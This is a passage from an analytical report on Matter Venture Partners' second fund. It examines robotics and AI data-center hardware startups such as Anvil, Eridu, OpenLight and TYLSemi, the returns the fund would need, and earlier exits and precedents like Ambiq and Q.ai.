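Unlike Rhoda and Tacta, Anvil has some sales figures. At eight months old, it had more than 50 customers, had shipped more than 100 units and had at least $1 million in revenue, according to longform.social. Its customers included Nvidia's GEAR robotics laboratory. If the revenue was close to $1 million and came entirely from those units, each sold for around $10,000. These sales are promising, but they are little evidence of how well robots work, because the customers are buying tools for research and development.

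Anvil can make money whether video-based models or VLAs turn out to be better, since training either kind requires robots. But its sales depend on other companies' research budgets, and many of those companies are startups that rely on venture capital. If investors lose interest in robots, Anvil's orders could fall quickly. Its most successful customers may also outgrow the kits, because a company that needs 10,000 arms can design its own or go straight to a Chinese manufacturer. Anvil will need to sell them software or data services that are still useful at that stage.

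Xia also disagrees with Rhoda about what a robot should look like. In *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, an interview with Asplund, he argues that humanoids are needlessly complicated for much of the near-term market, including food preparation, packing and light manufacturing. Xia sells robot arms, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but Rhoda's factory test also used off-the-shelf robots rather than the humanoids it is developing.

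## Eridu, OpenLight and TYLSemi: hardware for AI data centers

Much of what Matter backed in 2026 is hardware for data centers. Hsieh was thinking of data centers, not robots, when he said in 聯合新聞網 that energy worried him more than memory chips.

Memory supply was an obvious worry. AI companies were buying so much memory that shares in Micron, which makes it, rose 38 percent in one week in May, Fortune (2026) reported. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed the chip industry since the 1980s, told the magazine that the boom looked like earlier ones, only bigger, and would also pass. High prices lead memory makers to build more factories, and prices then fall. Electricity supply is harder to expand, because a new data center may have to wait years for a grid connection.

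The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected that they would use about 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for roughly three quarters of the increase. Average power draw would rise from about 55 gigawatts to 114.

An operator that can't get more power can run more processors by making its equipment more efficient. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts, of which the network takes 10. If new equipment cuts the network's share by 70 percent, the operator can run about 7.5 percent more processors. The data center would still draw 100 megawatts, and more efficient hardware could even increase total demand for electricity, as better steam engines did for coal.

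### Why AI clusters wait on their networks

A developer training a large AI model splits the work among thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU calculates its part of an update to the model, then they all exchange results before the next step. The slowest link holds up the whole exchange, as the founders of the networking startup Eridu explain in Raptor Group's *Eridu*. If the GPUs calculate for one second and then wait one second for data, half their capacity is wasted.

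Eridu's founders give different estimates of how much time GPUs spend idle. Omar Hassen, the chief product officer, says in Converge Digest's *Eridu Raises Over $200M for High-Radix AI Networking Platform* (2026) that GPUs in many data centers are idle about half the time. Drew Perkins, the chief executive, says in The Next Platform's *Eridu Cuts To The AI Networking Chase With High Radix Switch System* that they are idle two thirds of the time. Slow memory, inefficient software and broken machines also leave GPUs idle, so a better network would recover only some of that time.

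Even so, the savings could be large. The founders estimate in their essay that each 10 percent increase in GPU use is worth over $1 billion for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That is plausible because, at $50,000 per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, the cluster would cost $10 billion.

### What more ports change

A switch receives data through one port and sends it out through another. No ordinary switch has enough ports for a large cluster, so engineers arrange switches in layers. In a two-layer network, machines plug into "leaf" switches, which connect to each other through "spine" switches. To avoid a bottleneck, each leaf uses half its ports for machines and half for spines.

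If every switch has k ports, the size of the network follows in three steps:

1. Each leaf connects k/2 machines and has one cable to each of k/2 spines.
2. Each spine has k ports, one for each leaf, so there can be k leaves.
3. The network therefore joins k × k/2 = k²/2 machines.

| Ports per switch | Machines in two layers | Switches in two layers | Machines in three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 96 | 65,536 |
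| 128 | 8,192 | 192 | 524,288 |
| 512 | 131,072 | 768 | about 34 million |

A two-layer network can connect 64 times as many machines if each switch has eight times as many ports. Connecting 65,536 machines takes three layers and 5,120 switches with 64 ports each, but only two layers and 384 switches with 512 ports each. With two layers, data passes through at most three switches instead of five, which reduces delay, and the network needs half as many cables between switches. Using fewer cables saves power because long cables usually have an optical transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. The power saving is smaller than the drop in switches suggests, though, because a 512-port switch uses more power than a 64-port one.

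Port counts can be misleading because a chipmaker can divide the same capacity into more, slower ports. The newest switch chips carry 102.4 terabits a second, enough for 128 ports at 800 gigabits or 512 at 200. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip offers this choice in an Edgecore switch (Converge Digest, *Edgecore Debuts First 102.4 Tbps Open Switches for AI Fabrics*, 2026). Marvell's Teralynx T100 also has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits, and Marvell was due to send samples to customers in July (Morgan, *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*, 2026).

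An operator could build a two-layer network for 131,072 machines without Eridu. To give each machine 800 gigabits a second, it could build four such networks side by side and connect every machine to all four, using 3,072 switches in total. A single network could do the same with 768 switches, but each would need a capacity of about 410 terabits a second, four times that of the newest chips.

### Eridu's unfinished switch

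Eridu wants to make that kind of leap. It has not published its switch's port count, and Network World's *Eridu exits stealth with $200M to rebuild AI networking* (2026) reported in March that it had given no specifications or release date. The best clue is a company chart, from which The Next Platform concludes that one switching system will connect up to 5,120 GPUs directly and a two-layer network more than a million. The port count remains unclear because, by the k²/2 formula, a million machines would need switches with about 1,400 ports, while 5,120 ports would be enough for 13 million.

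The direct connections matter because GPUs work fastest in a "scale-up" group, where each can quickly reach the others' memory. Nvidia's standard group has 72 GPUs, so a group of 5,120 would be about 71 times as large. Rivals are enlarging their groups too. Broadcom (2026) describes single-layer groups of 128, 256 and more than 512 processors.

Eridu promises savings of up to 40 percent in capital costs and 70 percent in network power. Converge Digest understands the 40 percent to apply only to the network. The Next Platform puts networks at a little over 20 percent of an AI cluster's hardware cost, so on that reading the cluster's hardware would cost up to about 8 percent less.

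Perkins also says one Eridu switch can replace up to 30 others, according to SiliconANGLE's *With $200M in funding, Eridu wants to break through the network wall* (2026). But the founders expect 90 percent fewer switches overall in their essay, so each would replace about ten on average. The Next Platform thinks the gap between far fewer switches and only 40 percent lower costs is a sign that Eridu plans large profits. The gap could also mean the switch will be very expensive to make.

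Investors are betting mainly on Eridu's founders. Perkins co-founded Lightera, which Ciena bought for about $550 million, and Infinera, which Nokia later bought for $2.3 billion. ABC Money's *Series A Funding Explodes To $200M For AI Startup Eridu* (2026) reports that Hsieh told the investor John Doerr about Eridu, and that Doerr, who had backed one of Perkins's earlier companies, wanted to invest immediately. Eridu has raised about $230 million in all.

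In March Eridu had no official customers, although Perkins said several of the largest cloud companies were helping to shape the design. The new money was meant to "complete development". *The 10 Hottest Networking Startups Of 2026* (Narcisi, 2026) reports no product launch by Eridu as of 4 December, while Aria Networks, also on the list, has put its AI networking platform on general sale.

The delay matters because established companies keep improving. NVIDIA says customers are already adopting its 102.4-terabit system, and IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* describes a Cisco chip with the same capacity. The Next Platform presumes that Eridu's chart compares its switch with the previous generation, which had 51.2 terabits. A tenfold lead over that generation is only fivefold over the current one. Capacity doubles every two to three years, so the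 lead could shrink to two and a half times before Eridu sells many switches.

### OpenLight and the laser on the chip

OpenLight helps companies design chips that send data as light. Copper wires lose more of a signal as the data rate rises, partly because a rapidly changing current crowds into the wire's outer layer and meets more resistance. If a tenth of the signal's power survives one meter of cable, only a hundredth survives two meters. A higher data rate has much the same effect as a longer cable, so the sender has to use more power or another chip has to rebuild the signal along the way. Optical fiber typically loses less than a tenth of the light's power over a kilometer, almost regardless of the data rate.

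Converting electrical signals to light and back also takes energy, so fiber saves power only on links long or fast enough that copper would use more. Data centers therefore still use copper for many links within a rack and fiber for longer ones. As data rates rise, fiber becomes worthwhile at shorter distances.

Chipmakers want to build optical parts in silicon, which their factories already handle well. Silicon can guide light, but it makes a very poor laser because its electrons release most of their energy as heat. Electrons in indium phosphide, another semiconductor, release much more of their energy as light. Silicon optical chips have therefore usually needed a separate laser, which the manufacturer must align with a channel less than a thousandth of a millimeter wide.

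OpenLight's process combines indium phosphide and silicon on one chip. The indium phosphide laser produces a steady beam, a modulator varies the beam to encode the data, and silicon channels guide it towards the fiber. At the other end, a detector turns the light back into an electrical signal. The factory makes the laser in place, which avoids much of the work of aligning it. But lasers wear out faster when hot, and a technician can't replace a built-in laser without replacing the whole chip.

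OpenLight supplies customers with a design kit containing a library of tested parts and the rules for combining them. Customers use the kit to design their own chips, which Tower Semiconductor can then manufacture. This arrangement is very close to the fab in Huang's analogy, except that the products are optical chips.

OpenLight says more than 25 companies use the kit to design and make chips. This is good evidence that outside engineers can work with the process, but not a good measure of sales, since some of the designs may never get past a test chip. Not all of the companies serve AI data centers, as some work in telecommunications, sensing and quantum computing. Semiconductor Today's *OpenLight secures $50m in Series A-1 funding, boosting total raised to $84m* (2026) links to an earlier report of the first volume production orders, which are better evidence of sales and put OpenLight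 further along than Eridu or TYLSemi.

The $50 million round that Matter led in April will pay for more parts in the kit, including a 400-gigabit modulator, and for standard designs that carry 1.6 and 3.2 terabits a second. Eight 400-gigabit channels would make a 3.2-terabit link.

Other companies are working on the same speeds. Converge Digest reported in March that Tower had demonstrated 400-gigabit channels with Coherent, a large maker of optical parts. OpenLight therefore can't count on Tower to favor its designs. Nvidia already has switches with built-in optics in production, according to ServeTheHome (2026), and Broadcom and Marvell also make chips for optical links. Some of these companies could become OpenLight's customers, but the largest can afford to develop their own designs.

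Matter's investments in OpenLight and Eridu are somewhat at odds. Perkins calls optics "the least reliable part of the network" and wants to use fewer of them. If 1 percent of a data center's 100,000 transceivers fail each year, technicians have to replace almost three a day. Both companies could still succeed, because a cluster of a million GPUs would need a lot of fiber even with only two layers of switches.

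### TYLSemi's ready-made chiplets

Designing a custom AI chip, as Google and Amazon do, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. TYLSemi wants to make this affordable for smaller companies by selling ready-made chiplets for common jobs such as moving data and delivering power. The customer adds its own chiplet for the main calculations, and a manufacturer puts them all in one package.

Large chips are disproportionately expensive because a single flaw can ruin the whole chip. If flaws occur at random, the share of chips without one is e^(−DA), where D is the number of flaws per unit area and A is the chip's area. Tom's Hardware's *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding* reports TYLSemi's comparison of a single 700-square-millimeter chip with a 500-square-millimeter compute chiplet and four small connection chiplets, and gives a price of about $30,000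 for an advanced wafer. The table assumes one flaw per 10 square centimeters and a price of $20,000 for the older type of wafer used for the connection chiplets.

| Piece of silicon | Number per wafer | Share without a flaw | Cost per good piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip, 700 mm² | 76 | 50% | $800 |
| Compute chiplet, 500 mm² | 112 | 61% | $440 |
| Connection chiplet, 100 mm² | 640 | 90% | $35 |

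A full set of chiplets would cost about $580, roughly a quarter less than the single chip. More complicated packaging would reduce the saving, as would the common practice of switching off a damaged part of a large chip and selling the rest.

TYLSemi claims a much bigger saving, from a unit price of $3,000 for the single chip to a cost of around $600 for the chiplet version. The $600 is close to the estimate above, but the $3,000 is nearly four times as high. The $3,000 may include a supplier's profit, which would make the comparison unfair.

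For 100,000 units, TYLSemi also gives total costs of $350 million for the single chip and $150 million for the chiplets. Subtracting the unit costs leaves $50 million and $90 million, respectively, for everything else, including development. By these figures, chiplets would cost more to develop, although the company says its approach can cut development costs by up to half. TYLSemi calls the numbers illustrative, and they are not good evidence for the savings it claims.

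Reuse is a better argument for chiplets. The circuits that move data in and out of a chip benefit less from newer manufacturing processes than the circuits that do calculations, so a customer could upgrade its compute chiplet and keep the same connection chiplets. In SiliconANGLE's *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding* (2026), TYLSemi's chief executive, Mohit Gupta, says Meta used chiplets to produce four AI chip designs in two years instead of at least four years. But Meta works with Broadcom and others on its custom chips, so its experience supports the case for chiplets in general rather than for TYLSemi.

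TYLSemi's power chiplet is the product most relevant to Hsieh's worry about energy. A processor that uses 1,000 watts at 1 volt needs 1,000 amps. The power lost as heat along the way is the current squared times the resistance, so a resistance of 0.0001 ohms would waste 100 watts. At 2 volts, the same processor power needs only 500 amps, and the loss falls to 25 watts. Intel Capital's *Feeding the Leviathan* compares this to high-voltage transmission lines. TYLSemi's chiplet lowers the voltage inside the package, so the large current travels only a short distance. The conversion wastes some power, and TYLSemi has not yet published a measured saving.

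Splitting up a chip also uses more energy, because signals need extra power to cross between pieces. Marvell kept its new switch chip in one piece and told Morgan that this cut power use by 25 percent. TYLSemi's customers may save on manufacturing but pay a little more for electricity.

In its July announcement, TYLSemi (2026) called its chiplets "production-ready", but customers will not get samples until 2027. The memory chiplets are only planned. TYLSemi also offers to develop a customer's whole chip, from a finished compute design to production at TSMC, and says this could take about a year at best. It expects customers' chips to reach the market in 2029 or 2030, so Matter may not know for several years whether the approach works.

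Gupta and his co-founder, Sunil Bhardwaj, came from Alphawave, a chip connection company that Qualcomm bought for about $2.4 billion. Their main competitors are Broadcom and Marvell, whose fast connections are available only to companies that develop a chip with them, according to Nellis in *TYLSemi raises $43 million to create building blocks of custom AI chips*. TYLSemi uses open standards instead, so customers should be able to mix its chiplets with other suppliers'. Gupta admits that the main standard, UCIe, is still maturing, and that TYLSemi may sometimes have to supply the technology for both ends of a connection. Until the standard matures, customers will be less free to switch suppliers than TYLSemi's use of open standards implies.

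### Does data center hardware count as physical AI?

None of these three companies makes a machine that senses and acts, but they arguably belong in a physical AI fund because developers train robot models in data centers, and some robots are controlled from there. That computing can be expensive, as Astra's bottle test showed, and lower costs would make it worthwhile to use robots for more jobs. A fund that invests in the chips and networks robots rely on could also profit regardless of which robot company succeeds.

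The same argument would include power stations, so a more useful test is how much business a company would lose if robots failed to catch on. Eridu would lose very little. CRN's *AI Networking Startup Eridu Steps Out Of Stealth* says the company's first customers will be the largest cloud companies, which need networks for chatbots and software agents anyway. TYLSemi is aiming mainly at data center processors and networking chips. OpenLight has a slightly better claim, since its technology also has uses in automotive and industrial sensing, and a robot could use a laser sensor to measure distances.

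In OpenLight's April announcement, Matter itself described its field as "semiconductor, electronics, and Physical AI innovations", listing physical AI separately from chips. ChipAgents, which says 80 semiconductor companies use its design software, has even less to do with robots.

These companies are better described as hard tech, or AI infrastructure, than as physical AI. The label matters to an LP because the risks are different. If AI companies cut their spending on data centers, Eridu and TYLSemi could lose their likely customers before they have anything to sell, while Path Robotics could go on welding ships and trailers. If robots disappoint, the data center companies could still do well. An LP that uses this fund to bet on robots is also betting that the data center boom will last until Eridu's and TYLSemi's products are ready.

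## What the fund must earn, and what similar investments have paid

Matter's LPs will judge its second fund by how much cash it returns. Venture funds commonly aim to triple their LPs' money. Matter's terms are not public, so the calculations below are illustrative and assume the usual 2 percent yearly fee and 20 percent share of the profit.

### How large the winners must be

1. A fee of 2 percent on $450 million is $9 million a year, or $90 million over ten years, which leaves $360 million to invest.
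2. Tripling the LPs' money means paying them $1.35 billion, a profit of $900 million.
3. The GP keeps 20 percent of the profit, so $900 million is only 80 percent of what the fund has to make. The full profit must be $1.125 billion.
4. Adding back the original $450 million, the fund needs $1.575 billion from its startups, or about 4.4 times what it invested.

If the fund owns 10 percent of each company when it sells, those companies must together be worth $15.75 billion, more than six times Path Robotics' latest valuation.

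| LPs get back | Fund must bring in | Multiple of money invested | Companies' combined value at 10% ownership | At 5% ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their money, no profit | $450 million | 1.25 | $4.5 billion | $9 billion |
| 2 times | $1.01 billion | 2.8 | $10.1 billion | $20.3 billion |
| 3 times | $1.575 billion | 4.4 | $15.75 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 5 times | $2.7 billion | 7.5 | $27 billion | $54 billion |

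The return Matter needs may be slightly lower, because many firms reduce their fee after the first few years or reinvest the money from early sales of their holdings. If fees came to $60 million instead of $90 million, the startups would have to return about 4 times the investment.

The gains will also be very uneven. Suppose the fund puts $14.4 million into each of 25 companies. Twelve return nothing, eight return exactly what the fund put in, and four return five times as much. Those 24 companies would return about $400 million in total, so the last one would have to return nearly $1.2 billion, or 81 times what the fund invested in it. If the fund owned 10 percent of that company, the company would have to be worth almost $12 billion.

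Kristina Shen of Chemistry applies a similar test to every early investment. She told Garfinkle that she asks whether a company can be "a fund returner", meaning that it could pay back the whole fund by itself. For Matter, such a company would have to be worth $4.5 billion if the fund still owned a tenth of it.

### Dilution and delay

To own 10 percent of a company at the end, a fund usually has to buy about 20 percent at the start. If each later round sells a fifth of the company, a 20 percent stake falls to 10.2 percent after three rounds and 6.6 percent after five. At 6.6 percent, the companies would have to be worth $24 billion, compared with $15.75 billion at 10 percent. The fund can keep its percentage by buying more shares in later rounds, but it pays a higher price for them and so makes less on each dollar.

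This is a particular problem in AI hardware because the later rounds are so large. Etched, a startup that makes AI chips, raised $700 million in August 2026. An investor that owned 10 percent would have needed to put in $70 million to keep its share, nearly a fifth of what Matter's second fund can invest.

Delay also lowers the annual return. Tripling money in eight years is a return of 14.7 percent a year, but over 12 years it is 9.6 percent. As a simplification, this assumes LPs pay everything on the first day and get everything back on the last. To earn 14.7 percent a year over 12 years, LPs would need 5.2 times their money, and the startups would have to return 7.8 times the investment. If the fund's stakes had also shrunk to 6.6 percent, the companies would have to be worth a combined $43 billion or so.

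### Ambiq's share price since its listing

Matter has two results so far, both almost certainly from its first fund. One is Ambiq, which makes chips that run AI on very little power in small devices. It raised $110.4 million in a New York Stock Exchange listing and began trading on 30 July 2025 (Ambiq, 2025).

Matter invested fairly late, paying $10 million for preferred shares in a round that ran from August 2023 to July 2024. Those shares became 394,991 ordinary shares, so Matter paid about $25.32 for each, slightly more than the $24 the public paid at the listing. It also got a warrant to buy another 238,931 shares at $12.60 each. According to FinancialReports' *SEC Form 4* (2026), it used the warrant in full on 18 February 2026, for about $3 million. In total, Matter has paid $13 million for 633,920 shares.

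| Date | Price per share | Value of Matter's 633,920 shares | Multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, listing | $24.00 | $15.2 million | 1.2 |
| 22 January 2026 | $32.70 | $20.7 million | 1.6 |
| Late May 2026 | $81.57 | $51.7 million | 4.0 |
| 25 November 2026 | $35.98 | $22.8 million | 1.8 |

The first two rows count the warrant shares as if Matter had already bought them. The January price comes from Ambiq Micro's *Prospectus* (2026) for a second share sale, the May price from an insider's sale, and the last price from MarketBeat's *Ambiq Micro (NYSE:AMBQ) Shares Down 10.6%*.

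Matter seems to have kept its shares throughout. Ambiq Micro's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists all 633,920 shares under Hsieh, a director, in April. Directors must report their sales, and blarkad's *Ambiq Micro, Inc*, a table of insider trades, includes none from Matter's stake between mid-May and mid-October. Ambiq's executives sold shares during those months at prices from $49 to $72. Matter's stake has lost more than half of its peak paper value, though holding it could still turn out to be right.

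More than half of the remaining gain comes from the warrant. An arm of Singapore's Economic Development Board also put $10 million into the round but apparently received no such warrant, so its investment has gained about 42 percent while Matter's has gained 75 percent. Getting good terms is part of a venture investor's job, but it is little evidence of whether Matter can choose successful companies.

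The entry price mattered even more. Kleiner Perkins put $30 million into Ambiq in early 2022, when Hsieh still worked at Kleiner. Matter invested less than three years later, after the price of new shares had fallen by more than half. At November's price, Matter is ahead, while the shares Kleiner bought in 2022 would be worth about $21 million, a loss of nearly a third.

Ambiq is also an example of dilution. Its share count rose from 18.3 million to 24.1 million in the first half of 2026, according to Ambiq Micro's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The new shares cut Matter's stake from 3.0 percent in April to about 2.6 percent in June. This was not a loss in itself, because the company received cash for most of the new shares and its net assets more than doubled. But if the second fund held stakes of around 3 percent, its companies would together have to be worth over $50 billion to produce the return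 it needs.

### Apple's purchase of Q.ai

In January 2026 Apple bought Q.ai, an Israeli startup whose technology detects facial movements to pick out a person's voice in a noisy place. Apple did not disclose the price, which Reuters put at $1.6 billion and the Financial Times at close to $2 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple acquires AI audio startup Q.ai said to be worth nearly $2bn*. Either price would make it Apple's second-largest acquisition, after the headphone maker Beats.

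Databases disagree about whether Matter made money from the sale of Q.ai. F4 Fund's brief, last updated in August 2026, says Matter has "no confirmed exits" and doesn't list Q.ai. Startupim's *Matter Venture Partners* (2026) lists Q.ai as an acquired Matter company. Startupim is right about the sale, since PYMNTS, citing Reuters, and the Israeli business press both name Matter among Q.ai's backers. Q.ai worked in secret until the sale, which may be why F4 Fund missed it. Ambiq's listing also counts as an exit under the usual definition, although Matter doesn't seem to have sold its shares.

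The date of Matter's investment is less certain. Startupim calls it a seed investment, but GV, one of the main investors, dates the seed round to 2022 and the Series A to 2023 in *Making Technology Disappear*. Matter started in January 2023, so it probably joined the Series A. The data firm PitchBook counts only one round, in 2023, which would explain why a database might label that round the seed.

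Matter's stake is not public either. In *Q.ai founders, employees share $1b from Apple exit*, Globes expected the three main investors to get $100 million to $150 million each, and smaller ones, including Matter, to get "tens of millions of dollars each".

The return depends on how much Q.ai had raised. PitchBook reports that it raised $25 million at a valuation of $53.4 million, in which case the 2023 investors would have made at least 30 times their money. CTech estimates that Q.ai raised about $100 million and that investors made roughly ten times their money, possibly more. The tenfold estimate looks safer, because Globes' *Q.ai* also gives $100 million and describes two funding rounds.

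If Matter invested $3 million and received $30 million, that tenfold return would be excellent for the investment and decent for a $300 million fund. But the $450 million second fund would need more than 50 exits of that size to triple its LPs' money. A winner can matter much to a fund that large only if the fund invested a lot in it.

The sale also involved some luck, because most hardware startups that run short of money without any sales do not find a buyer at that price. Globes reports that Q.ai's founders first tried to raise $200 million, but investors turned them down because the company had no sales. The founders then hired an investment bank to find a buyer, and Apple was interested.

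### Cerebras, Desktop Metal and the self-driving companies

In 2016 the venture firm Benchmark made its first hardware investment in a decade, co-leading the Series A of the AI chipmaker Cerebras. By the time Cerebras went public in May 2026, Benchmark's first check had grown 20.5-fold, according to Newcomer. That is about 35 percent a year over ten years.

Cerebras sold its shares at $185 in the listing. They rose as high as $386 but had fallen to near the offer price by the autumn. If the 20.5-fold figure was based on the offer price, Benchmark's gain briefly reached about 43-fold and then halved. Early investors often can't sell at such a peak because they agree to keep their shares for a while after a listing. Nearly all of Ambiq's earlier shareholders had to wait 180 days.

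If Matter's second fund made the same 20.5 times its money on a $14.4 million investment, it would receive $295 million, less than a fifth of what it needs. Five such investments out of 25 would bring in almost enough.

At Kleiner, Hsieh also invested in Desktop Metal, a maker of metal 3D printers that later failed. *Matter Venture Partners raises $300M first fund to invest in ‘hard tech’* (digiworrld, 2024) lists it alongside his successes, DJI and LuxVue. Desktop Metal went public in 2020 through a SPAC, a listed shell company that merges with a private business, in a deal that valued it at about $2.5 billion. A rival, Nano Dimension, bought it in April 2025 for about $179 million, and Desktop Metal filed for bankruptcy that July.

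Kleiner may still have made money, since it invested years before the listing and could have sold while the shares were high. But Desktop Metal shows why a listing shouldn't be treated as proof of success. Its printers were supposed to make metal parts directly from a digital design, which is quite close to what Huang wants from robots.

The self-driving industry is probably the closest precedent for a boom in physical AI. Investors put tens of billions of dollars into it between 2016 and 2021. Nayler and Vickery (2026), in *Robots*, add up some of the results:

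- General Motors lost more than $10 billion operating Cruise.
- Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI shut down.
- Uber spent $2.5 billion on its self-driving unit before selling it to Aurora.

Waymo got self-driving cars to work, but it took more than a decade. A fund with a ten-year life could have been right that the technology would work and still have reached the end of its term before it did.

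Few figures exist for hardware funds as a group, because venture firms rarely publish their returns. The best-known evidence comes from clean energy. Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and colleagues found in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2017) that venture firms invested more than $25 billion in the field from 2006 to 2011 and got back less than half. Companies developing new hardware, materials or chemical processes used the most money and earned the least. Many of them made commodities such as solar panels and fuel, where a newcomer can compete only on price. A new AI chip can sell at a premium, so the result may be too pessimistic for Eridu or TYLSemi. It seems more applicable to robots, because Chinese companies can build them so cheaply.

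### What robot prices assume

Nayler and Vickery, of the investment firm Activant, have tried to calculate what robot companies would have to sell to justify their valuations. Their main example is Figure, an American humanoid maker that investors valued at $39 billion after it had shipped about 150 robots. Fanuc, the largest maker of industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion at the time and had yearly revenue of $5.5 billion.

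This estimate assumes that Figure goes public in 2028 or 2029 at 15 times its expected yearly revenue. To be worth $39 billion, it would need expected revenue of $2.6 billion a year. If customers rent each robot for $1,000 a month, Figure would need to keep about 215,000 robots rented at all times. Its factory was making one an hour, or 8,760 a year if it never stopped, and the company's target was 100,000 over four years.

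This only lets investors break even. The same method can be applied to Rhoda AI, which was valued at $1.7 billion in its last funding round. Nayler and Vickery assume that a company licensing its model to other robot makers charges $500 a month per robot. At that price, Rhoda would need about 19,000 robots running its model to be worth $1.7 billion. For investors in that round to make 4.4 times their money, it would need about 83,000, and more if it issued new shares.

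The method is crude, since a rent of $2,000 a month would halve the number of robots, and a company growing very fast might sell for more than 15 times revenue. Nayler and Vickery also compare Figure's valuation with a Goldman Sachs forecast that the whole humanoid market will reach $38 billion in 2035. That comparison is less useful because a company's value reflects many years of profit, while the forecast covers one year's sales. Activant has invested in specialized robots, the kind Nayler and Vickery recommend.

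They do believe, however, that robot models improve predictably with more data, as language models did, and they point to Generalist AI, whose latest model folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help. If they are right, buying into a leading robotics company now could be like buying into OpenAI in 2020. But they worry that investors have already priced in that success. The five most valuable Western startups in humanoids and robot models were together worth more than $73 billion but had put fewer than 400 robots to work, having raised nearly $12 million per robot.

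### Rival funds and the price of getting in

Matter also has to compete for deals. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, raised $1.1 billion in August 2026 for its Machine Age Fund. That fund's targets, listed in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), overlap heavily with Matter's.

| Fund | Size | Main targets | Combined company value needed to triple LPs' money |
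|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Machine Age | $1.1 billion | Chips, memory, networking, storage, data centers, robots, home AI devices | $38.5 billion |
| Chemistry, second fund | $500 million | Physical AI, robots, drug discovery, computing, applied AI | $17.5 billion |
| Matter, second fund | $450 million | Chips, robots, quantum computing, manufacturing | $15.75 billion |

The last column uses the same fees and 10 percent ownership for all three funds. If they back different companies, those companies have to be worth about $72 billion combined. Other funds are competing for the same deals. Investors put $21.6 billion into robotics startups from January to early in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025, by Nayler and Vickery's count.

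Garfinkle thinks $500 million is an odd size for a fund in 2026, too small to rank with the giants but large enough to make a tenfold return very hard. Matter's fund, at $450 million, is close to that size. It would need companies worth about $55 billion to return ten times its LPs' money.

More competition mostly raises entry prices. CuspAI, a British startup that uses AI to design new materials, was worth $520 million in September 2025 and $2.6 billion ten months later, according to Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* (2026). Investors in the later round, which Kleiner Perkins co-led, need CuspAI to be worth more than $11 billion to make 4.4 times their money, compared with $2.3 billion for investors in the earlier round.

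Prices for AI chip startups have risen too. Newcomer reports that Etched doubled its valuation to $21 billion in August. It also reports that Benchmark beat several rivals to lead a round in Tendrils Compute, a very young chip startup already discussing a second raise at more than $1 billion. Darian Shirazi, an investor at the venture firm Gradient, said the new chip companies "probably will all do well". Even if they do, investors could earn very little if the price they paid already assumed that success.

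Competition affects an early investor like Matter by reducing the share of each company its money buys. A check of $14.4 million buys 20 percent of a company worth $72 million, including the new money. If competition doubles the price of the same company, the check buys 10 percent, which three more rounds would reduce to about 5 percent. To earn the same return, the fund would then need its companies to be worth a total of $31.5 billion instead of $15.75 billion.

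High prices help the first fund because they raise the value of what it already owns, especially Path Robotics. But the second fund has to buy at those prices, and it will probably still be buying in 2029. If the boom ends before then, as Ambiq's did in 2022, Matter could get better companies for less, provided it hasn't spent most of the money. It can also invest before a company attracts much attention, as it did with Anvil and Tacta, or offer founders something that a richer fund can't. An introduction to TSMC or Resonac might persuade a chip startup to accept a somewhat lower price, although Andreessen Horowitz could probably make the same introductions.
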